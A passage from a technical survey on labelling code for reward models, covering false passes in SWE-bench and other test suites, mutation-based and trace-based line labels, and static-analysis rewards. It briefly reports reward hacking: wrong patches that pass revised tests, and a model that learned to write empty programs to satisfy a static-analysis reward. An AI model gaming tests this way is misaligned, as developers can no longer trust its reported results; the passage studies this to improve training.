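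SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original fix had changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three systems, and 68 (7.8%) failed. It also generated inputs to compare each patch with the official fix, and found differences in behaviour for 260 patches. A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that when 77 of these patches were checked manually, 22 were judged incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

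Other audits give higher figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from one older agent, in which 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents stronger tests, created partly by inventing plausible wrong patches and looking for inputs that break them. According to Wu and colleagues, these tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). Some of the rejected patches may have been valid, so 20% is closer to an upper estimate.

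Wrong patches can still pass a benchmark's tests after the benchmark has been revised. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 387 of a newer benchmark's 731 tasks for revision. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) then used models to search for wrong patches that would pass the revised version, and to judge whether those patches were wrong. It found such patches for 23 of 100 tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often a policy would write such a patch.

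### From a 2% error to a 33% error

A hard label is positive if any of the K completions passes the tests, so a single false pass can make it wrong. After an unrecoverable prefix, every completion is wrong, and the label is wrongly positive with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the probability that a wrong completion passes. With q = 0.02 and Dai and colleagues' K = 20, that probability is 33%. The soft label for the same prefix should be 0 and averages 0.02.

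| Wrong completions that pass (q) | Average soft label | Hard label wrong, K = 8 | Hard label wrong, K = 20 | Hard label wrong, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 4% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 34% | 64% | 99% |
| 15% | 0.15 | 73% | 96% | over 99% |

Extra completions make a hard label more reliable when the tests are perfect. But if q = 0.02, going from 20 completions to 100 raises the chance of accepting an unrecoverable prefix from 33% to 87%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about finished programs. If developers keep sampling until a program passes, false passes limit the accuracy they can reach, however much computing they use.

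Binary search spreads the error, because a false pass at an unrecoverable midpoint also gives every earlier line the label +1.

### False passes cluster in weakly tested problems

The 33% figure is calculated as if every wrong completion had the same independent 2% chance of passing, whatever the problem. But with real tests, a wrong program that passes a fixed set once will normally pass it every time, and a gap in the tests lets through every program with the kind of mistake they miss.

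Zhang measured this clustering on 250 MBPP tasks, 77 of which had shown signs of weak tests before training began. On those 77 tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong at the largest single gap were all different.

Hard labels are wrong less often on average when the wrong completions that pass are concentrated in a few problems. Suppose that half of wrong completions pass on 4% of problems, and none pass on the rest. The average q is still 2%, but hard labels on unrecoverable prefixes are wrong about 4% of the time instead of 33%. Nearly all of these errors are on the weakly tested problems, where almost every such label is wrong. For an average q of 2%, the overall error rate can be anywhere from 2%, when each problem's tests pass either all wrong completions or none, to 33%, when q is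 the same for every problem. The average soft label is 0.02 in every case, though in this example it is 0.5 on the weakly tested problems.

Completions of the same prefix also share its bugs. When the prefix is all eight lines of `second_largest`, every sample is the same program. That program passes the three positive tests, so q is 1 and further samples add no information.

The same clustering makes weak tests easier to find. Zhang took 16 samples per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of the passing programs failed the extra tests. This share predicted which tasks would reward programs that fail the extra tests during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The check needs a stronger set of tests, which could also be used for labelling.

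### Correct programs that fail

Some test sets reject nearly all correct programs. *CodeContests+* ran the original CodeContests tests on 1.72 million labelled submissions and found that, for over 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests failed at least 90% of correct programs. The paper gives two main reasons. Only 67.1% of the generated tests obeyed the constraints in the problem statement, and the dataset had no special checkers for problems with several valid answers.

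Both faults can affect a problem about ordering tasks so that each comes after its prerequisites. If a generated input contains a circular chain of prerequisites, no answer exists. If the input is valid, many orders may be correct, but a test that compares the output with one stored answer rejects all the others. The worked example is vulnerable to a similar fault. Its problem statement guarantees at least two distinct values, so a test that expects `None` for `[4, 4]` would reject correct programs that rely on that guarantee.

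Repository tests often check details that aren't in the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that gives the function a different name fails. The 138 tasks were unusually hard, but the flawed ones among them make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

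OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers named tests that miss incomplete fixes as the most common issue in 9.4% of tasks. Most of the other flaws were overly strict tests or hidden requirements that a correct program could easily fail to meet.

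The machines that run the tests cause errors too. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, reran unchanged programs on computers that were also running training. A program's speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, so a correct program near a time limit could pass on one run and fail on the next. Software can also misread the results. Wu and colleagues report that fixing the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches in one subset of the benchmark.

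Random failures do little harm to hard labels. Suppose p is 0.30 and a correct completion fails by accident one time in ten. The soft label falls from 0.30 to 0.27 on average, while the chance that all 20 completions fail rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A test that rejects every correct program does much more harm, because all completions fail and every line gets −1, as it would for a problem the policy can't solve. When Dai and colleagues dropped programs for problems with no acceptable prefix, they may have removed some broken tests along with the difficult problems.

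### Generated tests and what they cost

Developers now use language models to write many of the missing tests. *AutoCode* (2025) combines three kinds of input: every possible small case, large random cases, and cases that target common mistakes. The small cases would expose the bug in `second_largest`, which fails on four of the six two-element lists of distinct integers from −1 to 1.

The *CodeHacker* system reads a particular program and writes an input intended to make it fail. A separate program checks that the input is valid, and a trusted solution supplies the expected output. The best model in the study found failing inputs for 65% of the wrong submissions it was given, and for 24% with its reasoning mode switched off.

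A model that writes tests without a trusted solution must also decide the right output, and it may misread the task in the same way as the policy. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that used model-written tests to grade model-written patches on 449 repository tasks. Among patches that passed, 21.8% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% of those from GPT-4o failed the hidden developer tests. After the models revised their patches using the same generated tests, these shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%.

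Adding a test to an otherwise unchanged suite can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so it can only remove false passes and add false failures. If each new test has a 1% chance of rejecting correct programs, a suite of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such test. Even at 0.1% per test, the chance is 10%. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the official fix.

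*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that filtering removes many but not all invalid tests, and uses partial credit to reduce the effect of the rest. If one test in 40 is invalid, a correct program that fails it scores 0.975 instead of the 0 it would get under all-or-nothing scoring, but a program with a real bug that fails one valid test gets the same score.

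Careful checking keeps false failures low. On ordinary contest problems, *CodeHacker*'s targeted tests cut the share of wrong programs that pass from 14.3% to 3.7%, while the share of correct programs that fail rose only from 4.0% to 4.1%. The validity of tests can also matter more than their number. With about 25 tests per problem, *CodeContests+* had over 80% more problems with reliable verdicts than the original dataset, which used 101 tests per problem. Verdicts counted as reliable if the tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Raising the number of tests from 25 to 98 brought further gains.

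Auditing both versions of the dataset took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. Labelling can require running every test on every completion. Dai and colleagues' Qwen experiment could require 60 million completions, which at 100 tests each would mean up to 6 billion test runs. The actual number would be lower because testing can stop at a program's first failure, but a passing program has to run every test.

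## Labels from altered programs and from comparing execution traces

Many training problems come with a reference solution, a program that passes the tests. Researchers use it to locate faults without sampling completions, either by introducing an error at a known place or by running it beside a faulty program to find where the two start to behave differently. Both methods are meant to identify faulty lines, whereas completion labels measure whether a policy can still finish the program.

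### One change to a correct program

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Let's reward step by step*, built an early PRM for code from altered MBPP solutions. They parse each solution into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of its operators, names and values, then use fixed rules to change one element at a time, such as changing an addition to a division. They label original lines "positive" and altered lines "negative" if the changed program fails the tests or "neutral" if it passes.

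They used the PRM to guide a search that writes a program line by line. The search keeps the first line that the PRM scores as positive, uses a neutral one if none is positive, and goes back a line if every candidate is negative. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model from 36.6% to 41.5% (about eight problems) and that of a 13-billion-parameter model from 41.5% to 44.5% (about five problems). The gains are smaller, about five and two problems, when measured from the scores that Code Llama's developers published for ordinary decoding.

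Fixed rules mostly reach single operators and list slices, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, have a language model make the changes instead. Their system, PRLCoder, labels prefixes as follows:

1. Cut the reference solution after each line, and label every resulting prefix positive.
2. For each line, have a "teacher" model write mutations, which should change what the line does, and refactorings, which should preserve it.
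3. Put each altered line back into the otherwise unchanged program and run the tests.
4. Delete everything after the altered line. Label the remaining prefix positive if the program passed and negative if it failed.

In the correct version of `second_largest`, line 2 reads `best = second = float("-inf")`. If the teacher changes it to `best = second = 0`, the program fails on `[3, -1]` and line 2, where the bug is, gets a negative label. Binary search with the middling policy almost never returned that line. PRLCoder labels it correctly with one call to the teacher and one run of the tests, because the location of the change is already known.

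### What a failed run proves

PRLCoder's label is like a hard label with K = 1, except that the single completion is the rest of the reference solution, which was written to follow a different line. As with other hard labels, a failure doesn't prove that the prefix can't be completed correctly. The prefix ending in `best = second = 0` still can be, so its negative label is right only if "correct" means free of faults, which is the meaning that suits this method.

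Some negative labels are false even in that sense. The table shows five changes to the correct function, tested on `[1, 2, 3]`, `[10, 7]`, `[5, 5, 4]` and `[3, -1]`.

| Altered line | Effect on the whole program | PRLCoder's label | Is the label right about faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: `best = second = 0` | Wrong if the second-largest value is negative | negative | yes |
| 4: `if x >= best:` | Wrong if the largest value is repeated | negative | yes |
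| 2: `top = second = float("-inf")` | Crashes, because line 4 reads `best` | negative | **no** |
| 2: `best = other = float("-inf")` | None | positive | yes |
| 6: `elif x >= second and x != best:` | None | positive | yes |

Renaming `best` to `top` on line 2 breaks the program only because later lines still use the old name. The PRM's training example ends at line 2, so it contains no error but is still labelled negative. Changing line 3 to `for n in nums:` causes the same problem because the loop body still uses `x`. A teacher that refactors freely will produce more of these false negatives than one that preserves every name, but Ye and colleagues don't report how many of their negative labels came from such changes.

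Renaming `second` is harmless because line 5 sets it before any other line reads it. Line 5 runs for the first element of any list, since every number is greater than minus infinity. For the same reason, starting `second` at 0 would be harmless as long as `best` still started at minus infinity. Software testers call such harmless changes *equivalent mutants*. PRLCoder correctly labels them positive. Ma and colleagues label them neutral, but they give the same label to harmful changes that the tests miss. Without `[3, -1]` among the tests, the real bug on line 2 would get the same neutral label as the harmless `>=` on line 6.

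*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which trains models to find counterexamples to faulty programs, avoids the ambiguity by keeping a change to an MBPP solution only if at least one hidden test fails. This leaves 7,358 faulty programs from 726 of the 974 problems and removes both equivalent mutants and undetected bugs. In PRM training data, the same filter would also remove refactored lines that pass. Those lines are useful because if every original line is positive and every rewritten line negative, the PRM can lower its training error by recognising who wrote the line.

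PRLCoder cuts the program after the altered line, so its training data contains the faulty line 2 but never a sound line 3 that follows it. The PRM constantly scores such lines during reinforcement learning, but its training labels don't establish whether they count as correct or incorrect.

### Reference solutions can be wrong too

Ye and colleagues first tried PRLCoder on MBPP, in a preprint with the same title as the later conference paper. They noticed that some faulty alterations passed MBPP's few tests, so they had the teacher model write extra tests to exercise every path through the reference solution. They then checked these tests by running them.

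One of their examples is a function that decides whether a number is prime. Its original tests used 13, 7 and −1010, none of which reached the line that returns `False` when a divisor is found. The added test uses 6, which reaches that line. The reference solution passes all four tests even though it returns an answer after trying only the divisor 2, and so calls 9 prime.

Every line of that reference solution gets a positive label, including the one with the bug. If the teacher had proposed a correct test for 9, the reference solution would have failed it, and a labeller who treats the reference as correct would have thrown the test away. Covering every path ensures only that each line runs during testing, and a line can run and still be wrong on other inputs.

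### Planted faults and a policy's own faults

A PRM will score programs that a policy wrote, and their mistakes may be very different from a swapped operator. A program may use an algorithm that can't work, solve the wrong problem or omit a special case. Changing one line of a correct program rarely produces faults like these.

Earlier research on bug detectors found a large gap of this kind. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a model on functions in which they had randomly replaced one variable with another. It was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the planted bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision (the share of reported bugs that are genuine) fell by 7% and recall (the share of bugs found) by 56%. When they also added correct code until bugs were as rare as in real projects, precision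 fell to 3%. Training first on planted bugs and then on a few hundred real ones, mixed with much more correct code, improved the results considerably.

These detectors were small models looking for mistakes that people make, so the numbers don't carry over to a PRM, though the direction of the effect probably does. Ma and colleagues found that their PRM for code recognised negative steps much better than their PRM for mathematics, and they suggest that the programming problems were simpler. Another possible reason is that the code PRM had learned from planted mistakes, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes the mathematics PRM had learned from, which a model had made and people had marked.

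Ye and colleagues address this concern in an appendix on "error distribution". They report that the errors in their altered programs overlap significantly with those of the policy before reinforcement learning, but the preprint supports this with only two examples. In the first, the task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the teacher and the policy both reversed the comparison. In the second, the correct program searches for lowercase words joined by an underscore. Both incorrect patterns drop the underscore, but the mistakes differ because the teacher's pattern looks for capitals followed by lowercase letters and the policy's looks for lowercase letters followed by capitals.

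Two examples show that a planted fault can resemble a policy's fault, but the appendix gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether the two distributions match. A better reply would be to sort a few hundred faults from each source by type and compare the proportions. It would be better still to test the PRM on policy-written programs in which a person had located the bug.

Developers can also make the planted faults more realistic. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model on real bug fixes in reverse. Given the corrected file, the model learns to choose where to edit and to write the change that restores the bug. This should make the faults more like those of human programmers. The policy's own failed programs, paired with minimal repairs, would be a more relevant source of faults for a PRM.

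### The reward model and the policies trained with it

The preprint's training set has 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative prefixes. On 1,119 held-out prefixes, the PRM's accuracy was 0.76 overall, 0.84 on positives and 0.65 on negatives. Labelling every prefix positive would have scored 0.56. So the PRM misses about a third of the planted faults and marks about a sixth of the sound lines as incorrect. If its errors on different lines were independent, it would accept all eight lines of a correct `second_largest` 25% of the time.

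The mix of labels matters here, as it did for He and colleagues. In the held-out set, 44% of the prefixes are labelled negative, as are about three quarters of those the PRM rejects. In a policy's programs, perhaps one line in 20 is faulty. If the PRM had the same two accuracies on those programs, only about 18% of the lines it rejected would be faulty. This assumes the policy's faults are as easy to recognise as planted ones.

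A detector in *Honesty Is a Race* shows a similar pattern. The detector, a 3-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on altered MBPP programs, correctly classified 66% of the faulty programs and 80% of the correct ones. It was given the whole function, which suggests that missing lines aren't the only reason the PRM overlooks faults.

Ye and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with different reward models to train CodeT5+, a 770-million-parameter model. The table gives results on MBPP+, their version of MBPP with the extra tests. Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes.

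| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| Original ORM | **20.1** | 39.7 | 57.9 |
| ORM trained on ranked programs | 18.2 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| Test results as the reward (PPOCoder) | 18.5 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| PRLCoder | 18.7 | **43.0** | **63.8** |

The original ORM was also trained on altered programs, but it scored each program as a whole. The policy trained with it had the highest pass@1, both overall and on the problems with the longest solutions, where Ye and colleagues expected line-level rewards to help most. At pass@80, that policy scored below the untrained policy, while PRLCoder scored highest. They suspect that the ORM was biased towards labelling code incorrect and so penalised some correct programs. The same pattern would appear if the policy had settled on fewer kinds of program, which would improve single attempts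 but reduce variety across 80.

The differences are small. The test set has 100 problems, so PRLCoder's lead of 1.8 points over the ranking-based ORM at pass@80 equals about two problems. Its lead of 0.2 points over PPOCoder at pass@1 equals a fraction of one problem.

The conference version replaced almost every part of this experiment. It uses APPS+, a cleaned-up version of APPS, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a policy with 6.7 billion parameters. Its PRM was about 75% accurate during training. The MBPP+ results and the accuracies for each class appear only in the preprint.

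| Training on APPS+ | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.0 |
| Basic ORM | 30.8 |
| StepCoder | 36.1 |
| PRLCoder, PRM on single lines | 35.2 |
| PRLCoder, preference pairs on single lines | 36.7 |
| PRLCoder, preference pairs on blocks | **38.8** |

StepCoder rewards whole programs and excludes code that never ran from the update. The policy trained with the PRM scored slightly below StepCoder, but Ye and colleagues took StepCoder's score from its original paper, so this comparison is looser than the others. The two best results use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which has no reward model. DPO takes two continuations of one prefix and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Altered programs supply such pairs. For example, after line 1 of `second_largest`, the original line 2 is preferred to `best = second = 0`.

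The labels therefore proved useful, but the best evidence for them doesn't come from a PRM. Ye and colleagues blame the weaker result on the PRM's limited accuracy, on unimportant lines in its training data, and on long prefixes that made later lines hard to judge. Moving from lines to blocks added 2.1 points with the training algorithm unchanged. This may be partly because a block contains more of the names it uses, so fewer harmless changes break the rest of the program, but nobody has tested this.

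### Running two programs side by side

Altering a program creates a fault in a known place. Comparing execution traces finds a fault that the policy made itself. A *trace* is a record of a program's variables as it runs. For the input `[3, -1]`, the traces of the faulty `second_largest` and the correct one differ immediately:

| Moment | Faulty: `best`, `second` | Correct: `best`, `second` |
|---|---|---|
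| After line 2 | 0, 0 | −∞, −∞ |
| After reading 3 | 3, 0 | 3, −∞ |
| After reading −1 | 3, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Value returned | 0 | −1 |

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) uses this comparison to direct the training signal. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of programs for one problem. Each program's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, and GRPO spreads it evenly over the program's tokens. If the faulty function has 60 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, each token gets about −0.008, whether it belongs to line 2 or to `return second`.

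Their method, EGCA, sorts the sampled programs before it assigns credit. In training, about 8% crashed or failed to compile, and the error message gave the location. Another 12% differed too much from the reference solution in structure or broke a rule derived from it. About 45% were correct. The remaining 35% ran and resembled the reference solution but failed at least one test, and only these go through the comparison:

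1. Take the first test input on which the program fails.
2. Run the program and the reference solution on it, recording the variables after each block of code. The average program has about 12 blocks.
3. Have a language model compare the two traces and pick the earliest block at which they differ in meaning.
4. Give the whole advantage to the tokens of that block and none to the rest of the program.

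If the chosen block is line 2, with about six tokens, each token gets roughly −0.083, ten times as much as before, while the total stays the same. EGCA doesn't train a PRM and uses the location directly, though the same location could serve as a line label.

A language model has to make the choice because some differences are harmless. Suppose a policy's program initializes `best` to minus infinity and `second` to 0, which is harmless, but omits `and x != best` on line 6, which is a bug. On `[5, 5, 4]`, the variables first differ after line 2, so a mechanical comparison would label line 2 incorrect and miss the bug on line 6.

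After training a 6.7-billion-parameter policy on APPS+, Kumar and colleagues report these percentages of problems solved:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| CodeRL+ (adds a training task on how programs execute) | 81.6 | 67.4 |
| EGCA | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| EGCA, blaming the last difference | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| EGCA, blaming a random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
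| EGCA with a 1.5-billion-parameter model choosing the block | 78.9 | 66.1 |

EGCA scored 3.1 points higher than GRPO on HumanEval and 1.5 points higher on MBPP, and training took 18% longer. The gain on HumanEval is about five problems, and the lead over CodeRL+ is less than one problem. The most informative comparison is with the random block, because it also concentrates the advantage on a few tokens. Choosing the earliest difference instead raised the score by 2.5 points on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP, so the location seems to matter.

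The benefit depends on how well the language model locates the fault. The standard model has 7 billion parameters. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EGCA did worse than plain GRPO on both benchmarks, although Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a meaningful gain. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the HumanEval score to 83.7 but lowered the MBPP score to 67.8. Choosing the wrong location could do more harm than spreading the penalty evenly, because a correct block would take the whole penalty and the faulty tokens would get none.

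### Programs with another algorithm, and code that isn't there

A trace comparison needs two programs whose intermediate values correspond. The one-line solution `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]` has neither `best` nor `second`, so its traces can't be matched with those of the loop. If a policy writes `sorted(nums)[-2]` without removing duplicates, EGCA can't identify the missing `set` as the error, so it spreads the penalty over the whole program, as GRPO would.

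A correct program can fare worse if it breaks a structural rule. A language model derives these rules from the reference solution, such as which kinds of loop or data structure to use. EGCA adds them to the policy's instructions and gives any program that breaks one a reward of 0, even if it passes every test. If the rule is to scan the list once without sorting, the correct one-line solution gets a reward of 0, and its advantage is negative whenever another program in the group scores above 0. Training then pushes the policy away from a correct answer. Kumar and colleagues say such cases appear rare and suggest exempting programs that pass every test. They give no count, but at most 12% of programs can be affected, because only 12% failed the structural checks.

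Error reports are easier to collect than other traces and need no reference solution. In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to score the edits in a patch. They label the edits in failed patches from the *stack trace*, the list of function calls still open when a program stopped. Of 9,248 such labels, 62% came directly from a stack trace, 27% from a rougher rule about which functions appear in it, and 11% from a uniform default for patches that couldn't be applied. Every edit in a passing patch counts as positive, even if it contributed nothing. The paper calls the labels "necessarily noisy". They would be of little use for `second_largest`, which returns 0 without an error. The test fails after the function has finished, so the function is no longer in the stack trace.

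Omissions are difficult for all of these methods. Suppose a policy leaves out lines 6 and 7, the branch that updates only `second`. Each remaining line is correct, but `[3, 1]` returns minus infinity. PRLCoder's alterations label only lines that exist, so they have no natural way to represent this fault. A trace comparison would find a difference when the loop reads 1, but would have to label one of the lines around the omission as incorrect.

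WebCatalyst, described in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to write web pages, mostly small browser games. An AI agent plays each game while the browser records which functions run, and another model judges whether each action worked. The system traces only the successful actions back to the code, because the trace of a failed action may lead to functions that had nothing to do with the failure. This can happen when the failure comes from missing code, which leaves no trace.

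The traced tokens get a larger share of the credit when the page scores above its group's average, and a smaller share of the penalty when it scores below. Before rescaling, untraced code has a weight of 1. The innermost function that ran has a weight of 1.5 for above-average pages and 0.5 for below-average ones, and the weight moves back towards 1 for the functions that called it. Adding this weighting to the rest of the system raised the overall score on browser games from 70.3 to 75.3. Accuracy on ordinary web pages hardly changed, going from 56.8% to 56.9%, but training reached that level in about 30 steps instead of 70.

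Crediting only successes avoids blaming the wrong line for an omission, but it can also credit a line that is wrong. The faulty `second_largest` returns the right answer on `[1, 2, 3]`, and line 2, `best = second = 0`, runs in the process. A scheme like WebCatalyst's would credit line 2 for that success and reduce its penalty when the function later failed on `[3, -1]`.

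## Labels from compilers and static analysis

All the labels described so far depend on running a program on tests. Static analysis tools, such as compilers, type checkers and linters (which look for suspicious patterns and poor style), examine code without running it. They need no sampled completions and usually report a line number, so they are an appealing source of line labels.

### Findings that later lines can remove

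Static tools can detect syntax errors, undefined names, operations on the wrong type of value and code that can never run. Some also look for security and resource faults. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for SQL injection, an attack that hides commands in the text a user enters. The detector traces user input through the program and reports a fault if the input can reach a database command without passing a recognised safety step.

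Most of these tools expect a finished program. In Python, four of the eight prefixes of `second_largest` don't parse, because lines 1, 3, 4 and 6 end in a colon and need an indented body. After line 2, a linter may warn that the function never uses `best` or `second`, although the next few lines use them. An error or warning on a prefix is a reliable negative label only if no later line can remove it.

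| Finding | Example | Can later lines remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stray symbol | `best = second = 0)` | no |
| Missing body | `for x in nums:` at the end of the prefix | yes |
| Undefined name | a function body that calls `helper(x)` | yes, in Python, by defining `helper` before the call runs |
| Type error | `"a" + 1` | no |
| Unreachable code | a line directly after `return` | no, but it may be harmless |
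| Unclosed file | `f = open(path)` | yes, by closing it |

Code editors constantly handle unfinished programs, so they use error-tolerant parsers. When such a parser finds an error, it inserts a missing piece or skips an unexpected one, marks the place and continues, so that other checks can still run on the rest of the code. But it marks both a loop whose body hasn't been written yet and a stray bracket that no later code can repair. To tell them apart, a labeller needs to know whether any continuation would make the program valid.

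### Checking whether a prefix can still type-check

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a check of this kind for a large part of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A prefix passes if some continuation would make it a program that type-checks. A recoverable prefix is defined the same way, but with "correct" in place of "type-checks". An ordinary type checker tests only whether the prefix is already a program that type-checks.

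In one of their examples, a partial program ends with `parseInt(num`. The variable `num` holds a number, but `parseInt` requires a string. The method handles it as follows:

1. Read the prefix character by character, tracking every possible position in the grammar along with the declared names, their types and the return type of the surrounding function.
2. Work out which types the unfinished expression could have (here, a number) and which type its context requires (a string).
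3. Search for a chain of operators, function calls and member accesses that leads from one type to the other. Adding `.toString()` turns the number into a string, so the prefix passes.
4. Reject any next token that leaves no valid position. The token sequence `, 10)` fails because it would end the argument while it is still a number.

The system runs this check as the language model writes. If a proposed token fails, the system sets its probability to zero and draws another. With the smallest model tested, 99.4% of first proposals passed.

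Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The table shows how many programs failed to compile when the models wrote solutions from task descriptions. The middle column assumes a perfect syntax check.

| Benchmark | Programs | No check | Syntax check | Type check |
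|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| MBPP | 2,304 | 248 | 233 | 117 |

The type check removed about 61% of the failures, compared with 9% for the syntax check. In many of the remaining failures, the model never finished the program because it got stuck in a loop after the system rejected a token.

Mündler and colleagues use the check to block tokens, but it could also label prefixes. Without sampling any completions, it would find the token at which a program stopped being completable. A "correct" label would reliably mean that some continuation type-checks. An "incorrect" label could be wrong, because the search stops when types become very complex and the tool requires some type annotations that TypeScript leaves optional.

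### Most wrong programs compile

A checker is *sound* for a property if it accepts only programs that have that property. A sound type checker still accepts programs that do the wrong thing. Judging by the published pass rates, about 2,540 of the programs written without any check in the experiment above were wrong. Only 540 of those (21%) failed to compile, so a perfect type check would have labelled every line of the other 79% "correct".

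The faulty `second_largest` belongs to this majority. It parses, gives every variable a value before using it and contains no unreachable code. Pylint, a widely used Python linter, should give it the same score as the corrected version, which differs only in its starting values.

With type annotations, the labels can even be reversed. Suppose line 1 declares that the function takes a list of integers and returns an integer. The faulty version starts both variables at the integer 0, and the type checker MyPy accepts it. The correct version starts them at `float("-inf")`, a floating-point number, so MyPy reports a wrong return type on line 8, even though the function returns the right integer for every list the task allows.

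### The reported line and the line at fault

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, were early users of error locations in reinforcement learning. Their system runs each program on its tests and, if an error stops it, applies one of three penalties:

- For an error with a specific location, such as an undefined name or an index outside a list, the tokens on the reported line get −0.3.
- For a timeout, runaway recursion or a program cut off at the length limit, every token gets −0.3.
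- For bad indentation or an unclosed triple quote, there is no penalty, because the cause is too hard to locate.

As in EGCA, each token counts for more when the penalty covers fewer tokens, so a penalty on one line has the same total weight as a penalty on the whole program. Many of these errors appear only when the program runs, so the labels do not come from static analysis alone.

Adding the line penalties to a reward for whole programs had a small effect. With CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, the share of APPS problems solved in one attempt rose from 1.37% to 1.41%, a gain of about two problems in 5,000. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 18.3% to 19.3%, a gain of about 50 problems.

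The reported line is often only where the error surfaced, but Liu and colleagues assume that it caused the error and that fixing it would prevent a recurrence. For instance, if `best` is renamed to `top` on line 2 of the correct `second_largest`, the program crashes on line 4, so line 4 gets the penalty. The original bug raises no error, so it never produces a line penalty.

Type checkers can also report an error on a different line from the one that needs fixing. Yao and colleagues show a temperature converter whose temperature parameter has the type "string". MyPy reports errors on two later lines that do arithmetic with it, although the natural repair is to change the parameter's type. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, the TypeScript compiler infers that an empty list can never hold anything, then reports an error on the line that adds a number to it. The fix is a type annotation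 on an earlier line.

### Static findings as rewards

More recent work mostly uses static analysis findings to score whole programs. Yao and colleagues gave a program a quality score of 1 if their detectors found nothing and 0 otherwise, then took a weighted average of this score and the share of unit tests passed. They also trained models on each of the two measures alone. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all the tests and the percentage that passed MyPy's checks, on problems adapted from APPS.

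| Reward | 0.5B model: tests | 0.5B model: MyPy | 7B model: tests | 7B model: MyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.7 | 21.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 |
| Tests only | 25.0 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 15.0 |
| Static analysis only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 56.5 | 94.4 |
| Both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 66.7 | 92.3 |

With the static reward alone, the small model wrote programs that nearly always passed MyPy's checks but rarely worked. An empty program has no faults to detect, and in early experiments a model learned to write empty programs and comments.

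Linter scores had a less clear effect. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared Pylint's overall score with the share of tests passed as the reward. They judged the Pylint reward better for three of four models, and for two of the models it took about half the training time. But the differences were small and uneven. Models trained with the Pylint reward solved between 5 fewer and 6 more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the untrained models, and each model was trained with a single random seed. Ouyang and colleagues ran Pylint only on programs that parsed, because its results are unreliable otherwise. The same rule would exclude half the prefixes of `second_largest`.

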